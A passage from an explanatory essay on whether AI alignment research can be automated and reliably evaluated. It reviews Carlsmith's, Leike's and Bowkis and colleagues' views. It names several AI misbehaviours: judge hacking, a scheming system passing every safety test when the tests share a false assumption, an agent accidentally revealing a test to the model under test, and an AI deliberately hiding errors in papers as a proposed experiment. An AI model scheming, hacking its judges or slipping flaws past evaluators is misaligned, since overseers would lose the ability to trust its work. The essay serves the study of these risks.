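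Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to improve a number, as Chen's agents did. The second kind is what he calls normal science, where experiments and mathematics constrain the answer but readers must still interpret the results. He puts most experimental safety research here, and is fairly optimistic because scientists have a good record of settling such questions. The hardest kind is conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He is much less confident here, because people have disagreed about such questions for so long.

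Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for checking the rest. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent results in the field with the help of an AI system that has never seen them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which tools help people find them. Carlsmith accepts that debate and similar tools may have limits. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even with the task broken into small parts and AI systems debating the considerations.

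In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed sceptical answer. They assume that the AI systems are not attempting sabotage, and worry about tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training on such judgement encourages judge hacking, and AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

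They also argue that a safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is correct. In a made-up example, an overseer initially thinks a new system is equally likely to be honest or scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal). Ten papers each report a reassuring result, which an honest system would always produce and a scheming one would produce half the time. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave. The assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, even a scheming system would pass every test. With this shared assumption, the chance of scheming falls only to about 9%, and ten more papers that rely on it would hardly reduce that.

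In most sciences, later work would eventually expose a false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, because people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. They also don't think debate or recursive evaluation solves the problem yet. Breaking the assessment into parts leaves questions on which experts may disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Somebody also has to combine the answers, and existing methods don't handle answers that share hidden assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up a task is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

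A strong objection to replicating results, one of Leike's workarounds, is that if the same model does every replication, it may repeat the same faulty interpretation each time. A reader made the related point, in a comment under Leike's post, that an AI doing research makes small judgements throughout its work, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so an overseer can't pick out the doubtful parts and check only those.

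Bowkis and colleagues' reply to Carlsmith is less decisive. They correctly object that nobody can directly measure how well a system's reliability carries over to tasks that nobody can evaluate, but success at level 2 is still some evidence about level 3, and people trust human experts on similar grounds. How much evidence it is depends on whether level 3 needs a different kind of judgement. Carlsmith says that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and his view of that task is fairly close to the sceptics' view.

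The rejected NeurIPS papers fit Leike's view, since experts could confidently judge work that the AI systems could not do well. But those papers were easy to reject. In *Note on something from the superalignment section*, an online discussion of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, Aaron Scher argues that people overrate their skill at evaluating papers because they remember the bad ones they spotted. He doesn't think it is enough to separate bad papers from the rest. For safety research, the important test is whether a reader can tell an excellent paper from one that looks excellent but has a hidden flaw.

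Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that comes close to this. One team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. Researchers could also use Chen's records to test Leike's original claim with little extra work. The agents had to describe each method in a short paper before anyone knew its score, so experts could read pairs of these papers and predict which method did better. Their predictions would show whether experts can recognise a promising idea, at least when a benchmark defines success.
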